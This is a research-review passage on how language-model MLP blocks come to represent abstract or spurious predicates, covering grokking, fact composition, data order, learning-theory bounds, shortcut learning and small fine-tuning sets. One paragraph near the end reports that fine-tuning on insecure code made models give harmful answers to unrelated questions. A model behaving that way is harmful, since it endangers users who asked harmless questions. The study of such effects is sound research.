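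Grokking also does not depend on MLP blocks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers of neurons. They suggest that it can occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. They also induced it by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information.

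### The mix of facts and the total

Adding equations from a fixed table increases both the number of training examples and the number of combinations in which each symbol appears. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities with 20 relations each, for a total of 40,000 basic facts. Two basic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", together imply a derived fact, "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The training set contained all the basic facts and some of the derived ones.

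With 7.2 derived facts per basic fact, the network fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps, and until then its accuracy on unseen derived facts was at most 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about fifty times as many steps. With 18 derived facts per basic fact, accuracy on unseen derived facts reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training set. Varying the number of entities with the ratio of derived to basic facts fixed at 9 changed the amount of data, but the gap between fitting the training set and generalising, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same.

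Wang and colleagues explain this by counting what each solution has to store. A memorising network stores every basic and derived fact in its training set. A network that looks up "Michelle" and then her birth year needs at most two copies of each basic fact, one for each step:

| Entities | Derived facts per basic fact | Facts to store by memorising | Facts to store by composing (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
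| 2,000 | 7.2 | 313,600 | 80,000 |
| 2,000 | 18 | 724,000 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 1,568,000 | 400,000 |

With more derived facts, memorising needs larger weights relative to composing, while more entities increase the weights needed for both by the same factor. Weight decay pushes the network towards the solution with smaller weights, and stronger weight decay sped up generalisation. Composing needs smaller weights for the same reason that forming "in state s" first cut 4,500 neurons to 200 in the example of cities and questions.

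The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts at different points in training. Once the network had fitted its training set, the name of the linking person was readable in layer 5 from then on. At first, changing the state there had little effect on the answer, but the effect grew as the network generalised. A probe could therefore have detected the intermediate condition well before the network relied on it. The experiment treats each layer as a whole, so it can't separate the MLP block's contribution from attention's.

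Wang and colleagues also included 5% of the basic facts in training only on their own, never as part of a derived fact. The network learned these facts but couldn't combine them, even after two million training steps. In their account, the upper layers carry out the second step of a derivation and store only facts that appeared as a second step in training. The rule the network learned worked for new combinations of facts only if those facts had appeared in other combinations during training.

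By contrast, networks trained to compare attributes such as two people's ages did generalise to facts that appeared in none of the derived training examples. They looked up both values in the lower layers at the same time, so one copy of each fact was enough. How far a rule generalises therefore depends on the order in which the network looks up stored facts, as well as on the data.

One way around the problem is to reuse the same weights in every layer, so that a fact stored once can serve either reasoning step. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) trained transformers of this kind on the same sort of data. In that data, 5% of the facts never appeared in derived examples, and the networks took about a million training steps to combine those facts reliably. With added examples that used each of these facts in both positions, the networks did so within 300,000 training steps.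 They arrived at the same two-step solution, so richer data had substituted for longer training.

When He and colleagues added examples for the second position only, accuracy on unseen questions again rose late, as in grokking. But the linking person no longer appeared in the middle layers when the network answered correctly. Good accuracy on unseen questions therefore doesn't prove that a network has formed the intermediate predicate. The researchers tried only a few such data mixes, so they can't say which ones lead to this false form of grokking.

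They also taught the networks 2,000 new facts. Networks with the real two-step solution could often use a new fact immediately as the first step but not as the second, so that solution was only partly a general rule of composition. Networks with the false form learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones at all.

### Varied wording and the order of the data

Variety in the data matters even for a single fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a model can memorise a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. For the model to use facts, pretraining had to present them in varied forms, such as paraphrases, translations or reordered sentences. Otherwise, accuracy on questions could be 0%, regardless of any later fine-tuning on questions and answers.

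The key-value picture of an MLP block suggests why. Suppose every copy of a person's biography uses the same sentences in the same order. The date of birth then always follows the same long string of words, so any condition that recognises this string predicts the date. If the sentences vary, only the person's name together with some request for a birthday reliably precedes the date. Repeating the original biography a thousand times would add data without making the name any more useful than the surrounding words.

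The order of the data can matter too. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt invented two relations, "dax", which linked a person to a city, and "wug", which linked a person to an animal. Each of 20 cities had its own animal, so if John Doe dax Tokyo, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained OLMo-7B on 80 dax facts and the 80 wug facts these implied, and then on facts about 20 new people.

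The model learned the training examples in every order the researchers tried. It could infer the new people's animals when the original facts came before their implications or were mixed with them, but when all the implications came first, it learned no usable rule from the same examples. Feng and colleagues propose that an implication trains later parts of the network to use a fact that earlier parts already store, so if the fact isn't there yet, the network can only memorise the implication.

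The 80 facts were enough partly because the model had already been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text about people and cities. The test also used the same 20 cities, so the rule generalised to new names but still relied on a list of city–animal pairs.

Moving weights between models gave more evidence of a separate rule. The researchers isolated the weight changes caused by training on implications and added them to a model that had learned different facts about the same 80 people. The average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, counting from 0, improved from 9.13 to 1.13. But the ranks of the original implications also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the same training had produced both a rule and some memorised answers.

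Where a fact is stored matters as well. In another experiment the model learned new facts that were either the first or the second step of a familiar inference, such as from a person to a city to its language. The researchers froze part of the model during this training. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is perfect and 9.5 is what guessing among 20 options would give:

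| Frozen layers | First-step fact | Its implication | Second-step fact | Its implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first two-thirds | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| last third | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The model learned the fact perfectly in every case, but it could use a first-step fact only if the early layers were free to store it, and a second-step fact only if the late layers were. The changes that mattered most for first-step facts were largely in early and middle MLP blocks at the person's name, although some late attention heads also contributed.

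### What happens in real pretraining

Ordinary pretraining uses mixed text, and nobody controls the ratio of derived to basic facts, so researchers instead compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows individual features across checkpoints of the Pythia models after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several networks at once so that they share one dictionary.

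A feature that detects the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", becomes less important over training, with about 53% of its measured causal effect at the earliest checkpoint, 33% at the second and 15% at the last. Other features first detect single fragments and later detect groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. They keep developing after accuracy has stopped improving, as the two-step solution did in Wang and colleagues' network. This shift from single fragments to groups also fits Cammarata's recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one property and extends to others. But we can't tell from the crosscoder whether an MLP block computed a given feature.

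Pythia learned narrow features before broader ones, while the network trained on 92 sentences learned broad distinctions before fine ones. Both orders could follow from the rule that networks learn the strongest patterns first. In the 92 sentences, the strongest pattern is the division between plants and animals. In ordinary text, common fragments and neighbouring words probably account for more of the early gains than any broad category.

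A mathematical analysis supports the part about neighbouring words. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated what gradient descent does to a transformer without MLP blocks in its first steps. After s steps with a small learning rate η, the output weights are approximately s · η · B, where the entry for tokens i and j is

B(i, j) = P(i) · P(j | i) − P(i)/V

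P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j | i) is how often j follows it, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The network first learns which words tend to follow which. Information about the wider context enters the weights with a factor of η², and the weights that decide what to attend to grow with η⁴. The network learns both later because η is small.

The attention weights also contain a measure of how interchangeable two words are, which is high when the same words tend to come before both. In a collection of simple children's stories, the words closest to "happy" by this measure include "sad", "excited" and "scared". Nothing in their spelling connects them, so a rough version of "is a word for a feeling" can come directly from counts of neighbouring words.

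The prediction matched the weights of a three-layer network almost exactly when training used a small learning rate. With a larger one, the similarity was still above 0.7 (where 1 is a perfect match) after 100 passes through the stories. By then the loss had fallen only from 8.00, the level of random guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35, so the network was still a poor language model. In Pythia-1.4B, which has MLP blocks, the pattern was also strong early on and then weakened, starting in the lower layers. Removing the MLP block's contribution made little difference except in the first layer. Im and colleagues suggest that Pythia's early MLP block may act much like attention's value weights, but this is a hypothesis, not a finding about abstract predicates.

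For the later stages of training, *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracked whole components of OLMo-7B through 40 checkpoints, from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and compared them with the finished model. It used 160 facts of ten kinds, such as capitals and film directors. It classed a component as general if it contributed throughout the sentence, and as specialised if it contributed only at the answer, either for one kind of question or for one fact.

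At first, most of the 32 MLP blocks were general. After roughly 150 billion tokens, when the model got more than 80% of the facts right, many began to specialise in particular kinds of question, but specialised blocks usually became general again. Attention heads changed more. The number that contributed grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and heads specialised in single facts changed roles constantly.

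This doesn't mean that MLP blocks learn general predicates first. A block contains thousands of neurons, so it will look general as long as some of them are useful at each word. Hakimi and colleagues point out this problem. They also used a much higher threshold for MLP blocks than for heads, and didn't study single neurons. They did find that the model needed much more data for some kinds of facts than others. It reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 104 billion tokens, and on facts about people's names only after about 293 billion.

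### Does a predicate form only if it helps predict the next token?

In all these experiments, training rewards only correct predictions. A natural guess is that a network represents a property if, and only if, it needs that property to predict the next token. In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) describe a case that supports this guess. They trained small transformers to fill in hidden squares on boards that contained objects made of several symbols. Knowing which object a square belongs to helps predict what the square contains. The networks came to represent different symbols similarly when the symbols played the same role, and changing these representations changed the predictions.

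In 2026 a researcher tested the guess more strictly by publishing predictions for two kinds of data before generating or downloading either. The test measured how much better a probe could read a property from a trained network than from an untrained one. The property would count as present if the gap exceeded 0.10.

The first dataset was paths through 100,000 small mazes. The next step depends only on the current square and the goal, so the researcher predicted that the network would not represent the starting square late in the path. But the probe identified it 20% of the time in the trained network and 5% in the untrained one. The researcher then weakened the prediction to allow for attention copying items forward from distinctive places in the input, even when they are useless. Properties that the network has to compute for itself should still be absent unless they help.

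The second kind of data was a log of requests to a NASA web server in 1995. The network represented the size of the first request in a session, with a gap of 0.17, as the weakened rule predicted. The rule failed again on the running count of large responses. It predicted that the count would be absent, because no single item in the input contains it, but the gap was 0.29, and still 0.22 after allowing for how far into the session the token came. The rule also failed in the other direction. The researcher expected the network to represent distance in the maze, but it did not.

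These models were small, with at most 13 million weights, and the tests have two weaknesses. First, "helps predict the next token" is too narrow, because attention can use the vector at one position for predictions at many later ones, and training adjusts the vector for all of them. A running count might reveal what sort of visitor is browsing and so help predict later requests. Second, the reported gaps come from probes that were themselves small MLPs and may have computed the count on their own. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't fully rule this out, because training may put the information needed for the count into a form the probe can use more easily. The failures are evidence against the rule as a claim about what a probe can recover, but they leave open whether an MLP block ever uses neurons to compute a predicate that improves no prediction.

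Being useful is not enough for a predicate to form either, unless it is useful on the training examples. Combining the held-out 5% of facts would have answered all of Wang and colleagues' hardest test questions, but it would not have corrected any errors in training, and the model did not learn to do it in two million steps.

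## Why do spurious predicates form when data are scarce?

Wang and colleagues' network never learned to combine its held-out facts because doing so would not have corrected any training errors. Scarce data can also cause the opposite failure, in which a network learns a predicate that corrects training errors only because it happens to match the right answer on the few examples available.

### Counting the survivors

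Suppose a network has to learn "the city is in Texas" from labelled examples, and a million wrong candidate predicates also compete for the job. Each wrong candidate agrees with the right answer on any one example half the time, as a coin toss would. It then survives n independent examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the expected number of survivors is 1,000,000/2ⁿ:

| Independent examples | Wrong candidates that still fit |
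|---|---|
| 10 | about 977 |
| 20 | about 1 |
| 30 | about 0.001 |

After ten examples, 977 other predicates fit the data as well as the right one, so a learner that picked at random from all of them would almost certainly pick a wrong one.

But most plausible wrong predicates are right more often than a coin toss. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of cases fits all 30 examples with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If all million candidates had that error rate, about 215,000 would fit.

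Learning theory has a standard bound that covers such cases. Let |H| be the number of candidates, ε the error rate we will tolerate and δ the risk of failure we will accept. A candidate with an error rate above ε survives n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any such candidate survives is then at most |H| · e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

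n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.8 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 336 examples. With at least 95% probability, every candidate that fits all of these examples is right on at least 95% of new cases. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million times as many candidates would raise it only to about 613.

### Where the assumptions fail

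The bound assumes independent examples, but examples drawn from text are rarely independent. Web pages duplicate one another's text, and thirty sentences from one article about a rodeo share a topic, an author and a vocabulary, so they may provide little more evidence than one.

The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples. In the earlier rodeo example, the predicate "the text mentions a rodeo" can satisfy the bound and still fail on texts from other sources.

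Another assumption is that some candidate fits every example, but no predicate does, because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable. A version of the bound for noisy data, n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²), guarantees that every candidate's error rate on the sample is within ε of its true error rate. With the same numbers, it requires about 3,500 examples.

Gradient descent searches over settings of the weights rather than working through a list of candidates. A single row of 4,096 weights, stored with 16 bits each, has 2^65,536 possible settings, and for that row alone the bound requires about 909,000 examples. Networks often generalise from far fewer, so training must favour some of the settings that fit the examples over others. Each mistake a predicate makes moves the weights only a little, so a predicate that is right on 90% of the examples can keep growing stronger instead of being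 rejected.

### Predicates that coincide

The counting above works only if each wrong predicate eventually misclassifies an example. If two predicates agree on every example the source can produce, more data from that source will never distinguish them.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two generalizations predict different colors for emeralds first observed after t.

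Whether "green" is a simpler predicate than "grue" depends on the starting vocabulary. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen". For a neuron, the starting vocabulary is whatever earlier blocks have written into the residual stream. A condition that already has its own direction there is simple for that neuron, even if a person would find it odd.

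Two predicates can easily coincide in text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 4,038 restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. A model trained on these reviews learns to predict that a review is positive when it mentions the ambiance. Four million reviews filtered in the same way would have the same effect.

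A small calculation shows why one varied example can do more than many repeats. Suppose a neuron should have the value 1 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones. It gives weight a to a signal for "mentions ambiance" and weight p to a signal for "is positive". A particular word is usually easier to detect than an opinion, so let the ambiance signal have strength 2 and the other strength 1. Every positive review in the filtered set then imposes the same condition:

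2a + p = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns, and repeating it doesn't narrow the solutions. Gradient descent from zero moves the two weights in proportion to the signals and ends at a = 0.4 and p = 0.2. The neuron's value is then 0.8 on a negative review that mentions the ambiance and 0.2 on a positive one that doesn't. Adding a single negative review that mentions the ambiance gives a second equation, 2a = 0. The only solution is then a = 0 and p = 1, which is the right predicate.

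A single exception among 4,038 reviews contributes very little to the training signal. Training has to continue until the network fits the exception, and a large network may fit it by memorising that one review.

### What scarcity does to a neuron's weights

Each training step adds a multiple of the block's input x to a neuron's input weights. After training on a few examples, the weights are therefore roughly their starting values plus a sum of the inputs that activated the neuron.

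Suppose each input consists of a part of length 1 that represents the right predicate and an incidental part of length 3 that comes from everything else in the sentence. Suppose also that the incidental parts of different sentences are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If we ignore the starting values and count each example equally, the neuron's weighted sums are:

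| Training data | A training sentence | A new sentence where the predicate holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 10 | 1 |
| 100 copies of that sentence | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 different sentences | 19 | 10 |
| 100 different sentences | 109 | 100 |

A neuron trained on one sentence responds ten times as strongly to that sentence as to a new case, so a threshold that suits the training data will miss the new case. Repeating the sentence in training does not change this ratio. With a hundred different sentences the ratio is close to 1, because the part they share adds up while the incidental part of each is counted only once.

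But if all hundred sentences mention a rodeo, "rodeo" is also a shared part and grows just as fast as "in Texas". Varied examples therefore remove an incidental property only if that property varies across them.

### A toy model of data size

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied the change from memorised examples to general features in a network small enough to draw. Each of its inputs has 10,000 features, of which about ten are active. The network compresses the input to two numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

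x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W gives every feature a direction in a plane. The plane doesn't have room for 10,000 features, so the network can reconstruct only some of its input.

Copies of the network trained on few examples put the training examples themselves at the corners of a regular polygon, and the directions of their features looked randomly scattered. Copies trained on many examples put five features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. The pentagon also works on new inputs, which contain the same features, but the polygon doesn't because no new input is one of the stored examples.

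To locate the change, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the space each item has to itself:

D_i = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

Here h_i is the position of item i in the plane, and ĥ_i is h_i scaled to length 1. An item with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each of T examples spaced evenly around a circle has D = 2/T. As the dataset grows, D shrinks for the examples and at some point jumps for a few features.

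The jump came at about 5,000 examples in the original experiment and at about 20,000 in a replication by Adam Jermyn. As the amount of data increased, the error on new data rose around the jump before it fell, a pattern called double descent. Jermyn also varied how rare the features were, and found that the jump came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. Changing the weight decay did not move it. The threshold of ten held less well for networks with more hidden dimensions, so we can't assume it applies to language models.

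Anthropic's later *Circuits Updates — July 2023* corrected part of this account, tracing the confusing behaviour between the two regimes to failures of optimisation. In better-trained copies, memorising gave the lowest training error for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples. With about 1,000 examples or more, the network memorised clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. A detector for such a cluster is close to a spurious predicate, since it covers several examples whose shared features may be an accident of the sample.

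The correction also means that the original networks learned general features at sizes where memorising would have fitted the training data better, so they generalised partly because training did not find the best fit.

The toy network has no hidden nonlinearity, so it is not an MLP block. Marius Hobbhahn still found double descent after adding a ReLU between the layers, and he designed some of the experiments in *More findings on memorization and double descent* to model the non-attention parts of a transformer. The measure D also has limits. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), networks trained on 100 examples had distributions of D that looked much the same whether the labels were real or shuffled, although the error on new data was 6.3 with real labels and 9.5 with shuffled ones.

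### Memorised text in real MLP blocks

Real language models show a similar shift with data size. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) tested small models of about 24 million weights that learn to restore corrupted text. When trained on little data, the models restored training passages perfectly but failed on unseen ones. With more data, they became worse at restoring training passages and better at restoring unseen ones, until they restored both at the same rate.

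The best evidence about MLP weights comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split the weight matrices of MLP blocks in OLMo-2 7B into many simple components and estimated how sharply the prediction error, averaged over ordinary text, would rise if each component changed. The average rise is high for components the model uses on many texts and low for components it uses on only a few, even if they are crucial for those few.

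Removing the low-scoring components in three late layers cut the share of memorised passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| arithmetic | 66–74% |
| reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

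After the edit, accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on one of the rarest kinds, the head of a company, fell by 78%. So MLP blocks contain both widely shared and narrowly used structure, as the toy model would suggest. But narrow structure is not necessarily spurious. The arithmetic that the edit damaged had often been correct, and a fact about one company has to be narrow. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

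Memorised and general structure can also share parts of a network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the components that language models use for memorised noisy training examples and for unseen clean examples. The components used for the clean examples appeared to be a subset of those used for the noisy ones, so the models memorised exceptions by adding to a general mechanism.

### Shortcuts on an inference task

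*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes the classic case of spurious predicates in language models. It studies models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although the last two sentences contain the same words.

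The training set contained 2,158 examples that fit the shortcut "if all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, the second follows from the first" and only 261 that contradict it. Of these 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could handle them with another shortcut about negation. McCoy and colleagues then built a test in which word-overlap shortcuts fail on half the examples. Four models, including BERT, did well on the ordinary test. On the examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object. Adding examples like those in the new test to the training data made the failures less severe.

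The word-overlap predicate is abstract by this report's definition, because it holds for pairs of sentences that share no word with any other pair, but it is also spurious. A unit that passes tests for range across topics and wordings may therefore represent the wrong condition.

A model does not always learn the correlations in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose shortcuts as small programs that return true or false for a text, which makes them predicates in the strict sense. They kept the programs that correlated with a label, edited texts to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured how the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten patterns in the same inference data, BERT relied on nine and the related model RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, they found no correlated pattern that the model relied on. Scarce or skewed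 data therefore make a shortcut available, but the model's earlier training and design also affect whether it learns the shortcut.

### Shortcuts during pretraining

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked such shortcuts through pretraining in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by comparing areas, by naming the country it has seen more often, or by always naming the country in a certain position. Frequency partly predicts the right answer, because how often a country appears in the training text correlates with its area (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales). At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how much each strategy helped to predict the model's answers.

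They trained models of 163 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text, and replaced a small share of it with correct comparisons:

| Share of comparisons | Approximate tokens | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | 0 or 110,000 | frequency, then position, and never the right comparison |
| 0.1% | 1.1 million | frequency, then position, then the right comparison |
| 1% | 11 million | frequency, then directly the right comparison |

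So the right predicate formed only above some density of relevant examples. When Chan and colleagues also made the countries about equally frequent in the text, the frequency shortcut weakened and the models learned the comparison sooner. But the main experiments tested the models on pairs that also appeared in training, so part of the last phase could be memorisation.

The same order largely held in the OLMo-2 models, which were trained only on natural text. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights never stopped relying on position for the country question. The 13-billion-weight model learned the comparison after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-weight model after about 400 billion. Early in its training, even the largest model usually relied on frequency when the correct answer was the smaller item, where frequency typically gives the wrong answer. *The Mechanistic Emergence of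 Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models first use which words occur together and later rely on something richer.

### Small fine-tuning sets

After pretraining, developers train a model further on much smaller and more uniform datasets, which makes predicates more likely to coincide. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several errors of the open model Tülu 3 to its public training data. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 examples taught it to reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". In those examples, "the question credits someone with an invention they didn't make" coincides with "the question asks when someone invented something". The trained model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

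The researchers then found that removing some of the 250 examples or adding questions about true inventions reduced the error, while the model still rejected over 90% of the false claims. This is direct evidence that counterexamples can separate predicates that previously coincided. Murray and colleagues also found misplaced habits in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected the statement that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Nobody outside the company can check which training examples caused this.

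A huge pretraining set doesn't prevent such errors. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts, giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. Accuracy was 90–94% when a fact appeared in its usual pattern, even with key words replaced by their opposites, but fell to 40–56% when the fact appeared in a pattern from another subject area. On the exact patterns, the model with 13 billion weights did no better than the one with 1 billion. However, the patterns were deliberately vague about which property they asked for, so the models had few other cues. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily models use such a cue than of how often ordinary data force them to.

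The cue can be as simple as the position of an answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was C 75% of the time. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with about 30% for the original model.

A spurious predicate can also be much more abstract. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains this as a shortcut in which the updates strengthen a general property that correlates with the task, because they can't separate it from what the task requires. Its method eliminated all misaligned answers in a 32-billion-weight model and kept 98% of its performance on the task, so the model did not need that property to do the task.

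A model trained on one repeated fact can learn an almost pure association. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six open models new facts, one fact per training run. The models recalled 97–99% of the facts but used them correctly in only 5–18% of two-step questions. Once a model has memorised a fact, the training error almost vanishes, so further training doesn't make the fact more usable. Copying the model's state for the entity from one layer to another, with the best layers chosen afterwards, raised accuracy on the two-step questions by a factor of two to six, so the information was present but stored where the later steps didn't use it.

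### A few long strings can beat many short ones

A long training string can contain several varied shorter ones. In October 2026, Henry and colleagues worked out how the number and length of training strings trade off for the kind of idealised transformer that Li and Cotterell studied.

One test task is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred. The correct predicate is false on every string shorter than 15 letters, so no number of such strings can distinguish it from a predicate that is always false. The learner needs strings that contain every letter. Only about 3 in a million random strings of 15 letters do, compared with about 92% of random strings of 75 letters.

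The general result has the same shape. With N random training strings of length K, the error on strings of any greater length is, with high probability, at most a constant times

B / (N · a(K))

B measures the complexity of the network and the target rule, and a(K) is a lower limit on the chance that a random string of length K is long enough to reveal any difference between the two. Below a certain length, a(K) is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, however large N is. Just above that length, adding a few letters to each string can help as much as multiplying the number of strings by a large factor. Once most strings are long enough, extra length helps little, and adding more independent strings helps more.

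Transformers trained in the ordinary way followed the predicted pattern. But the constants in the bound are too large to give realistic numbers for a language model. The theory also assumes simple random strings, whereas a long document may repeat one theme throughout.

### Rare topics in a huge corpus

Even trillions of training tokens can include few examples of most things. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a few topics are extremely common and most are rare.

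Suppose a corpus mentions a million topics a billion times, and the topic at rank r gets 1/r as many mentions as the most common one. The most common topic then has about 69 million mentions and the rarest about 69. Roughly 79% of the topics have fewer than the 336 examples required by the earlier bound. If a corpus ten times as large also covers ten times as many topics, the share rises to about 82%. A larger corpus therefore has more examples of existing topics, but it also adds new rare ones.

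Data can be scarce even for common topics, because what matters is how many examples distinguish the right predicate from the alternatives. The OLMo-2 corpus mentions Luxembourg 6.8 million times, but few of those sentences are likely to compare its area with another country's.

*RPDR* (2026) notes that large models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. A frequency shortcut like the one Chan and colleagues found would produce such errors.

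Predicates learned from common topics also help with rare ones. A model that has learned the predicate "names a city" from thousands of cities can apply it to an obscure town if the sentence makes clear that it is a town. Data remain scarce for facts specific to the town, such as which state it is in.

### Simplicity, weight decay and width

Many predicates fit any small dataset, so which one a network learns depends on which ones training favours. One hypothesis is that networks tend to learn functions that many different weight settings produce. Suppose one rule requires 10 particular bits in a network's weights and another requires 100. If both fit the data, a random search through the weights will find the first rule 2⁹⁰ times as often.

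Henry and colleagues use a random search as a stand-in for gradient descent. Their bound for a learner that returns any transformer fitting the data grows with the number of weights. For the random search, the bound grows more slowly with width when the target rule is simple. In their experiments, learning a more complex target took more data, while the size of the trained network made relatively little difference.

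A preference for simple functions helps a model learn the right predicate only if that predicate is simpler than the alternatives. Detecting the word "ambiance" is much easier than judging whether a review is positive, so on the filtered reviews the same preference favours detecting the word.

Weight decay also helps only when there is enough data. It then favours general solutions over memorised ones, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) recounts an argument by Varma and colleagues that the memorising and general solutions are equally efficient at a critical dataset size. Below that size, weight decay favours memorising. When two predicates coincide, weight decay favours the one with the stronger signal, since a stronger signal needs less weight. In the ambiance example, the solution with the smallest weights is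 a = 0.4 and p = 0.2, which relies mostly on the wrong predicate.

Extra width can make a network rely more on shortcuts, as Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang reported in 2020. The inference task illustrates a possible reason. A small network may be unable to store the 261 exceptions to the word-overlap rule, so it can reduce those errors only by learning some grammar. A wide network can keep the shortcut for the 2,158 examples that fit it and memorise the rest. Once its training error reaches zero this way, nothing pushes it to learn the right predicate.
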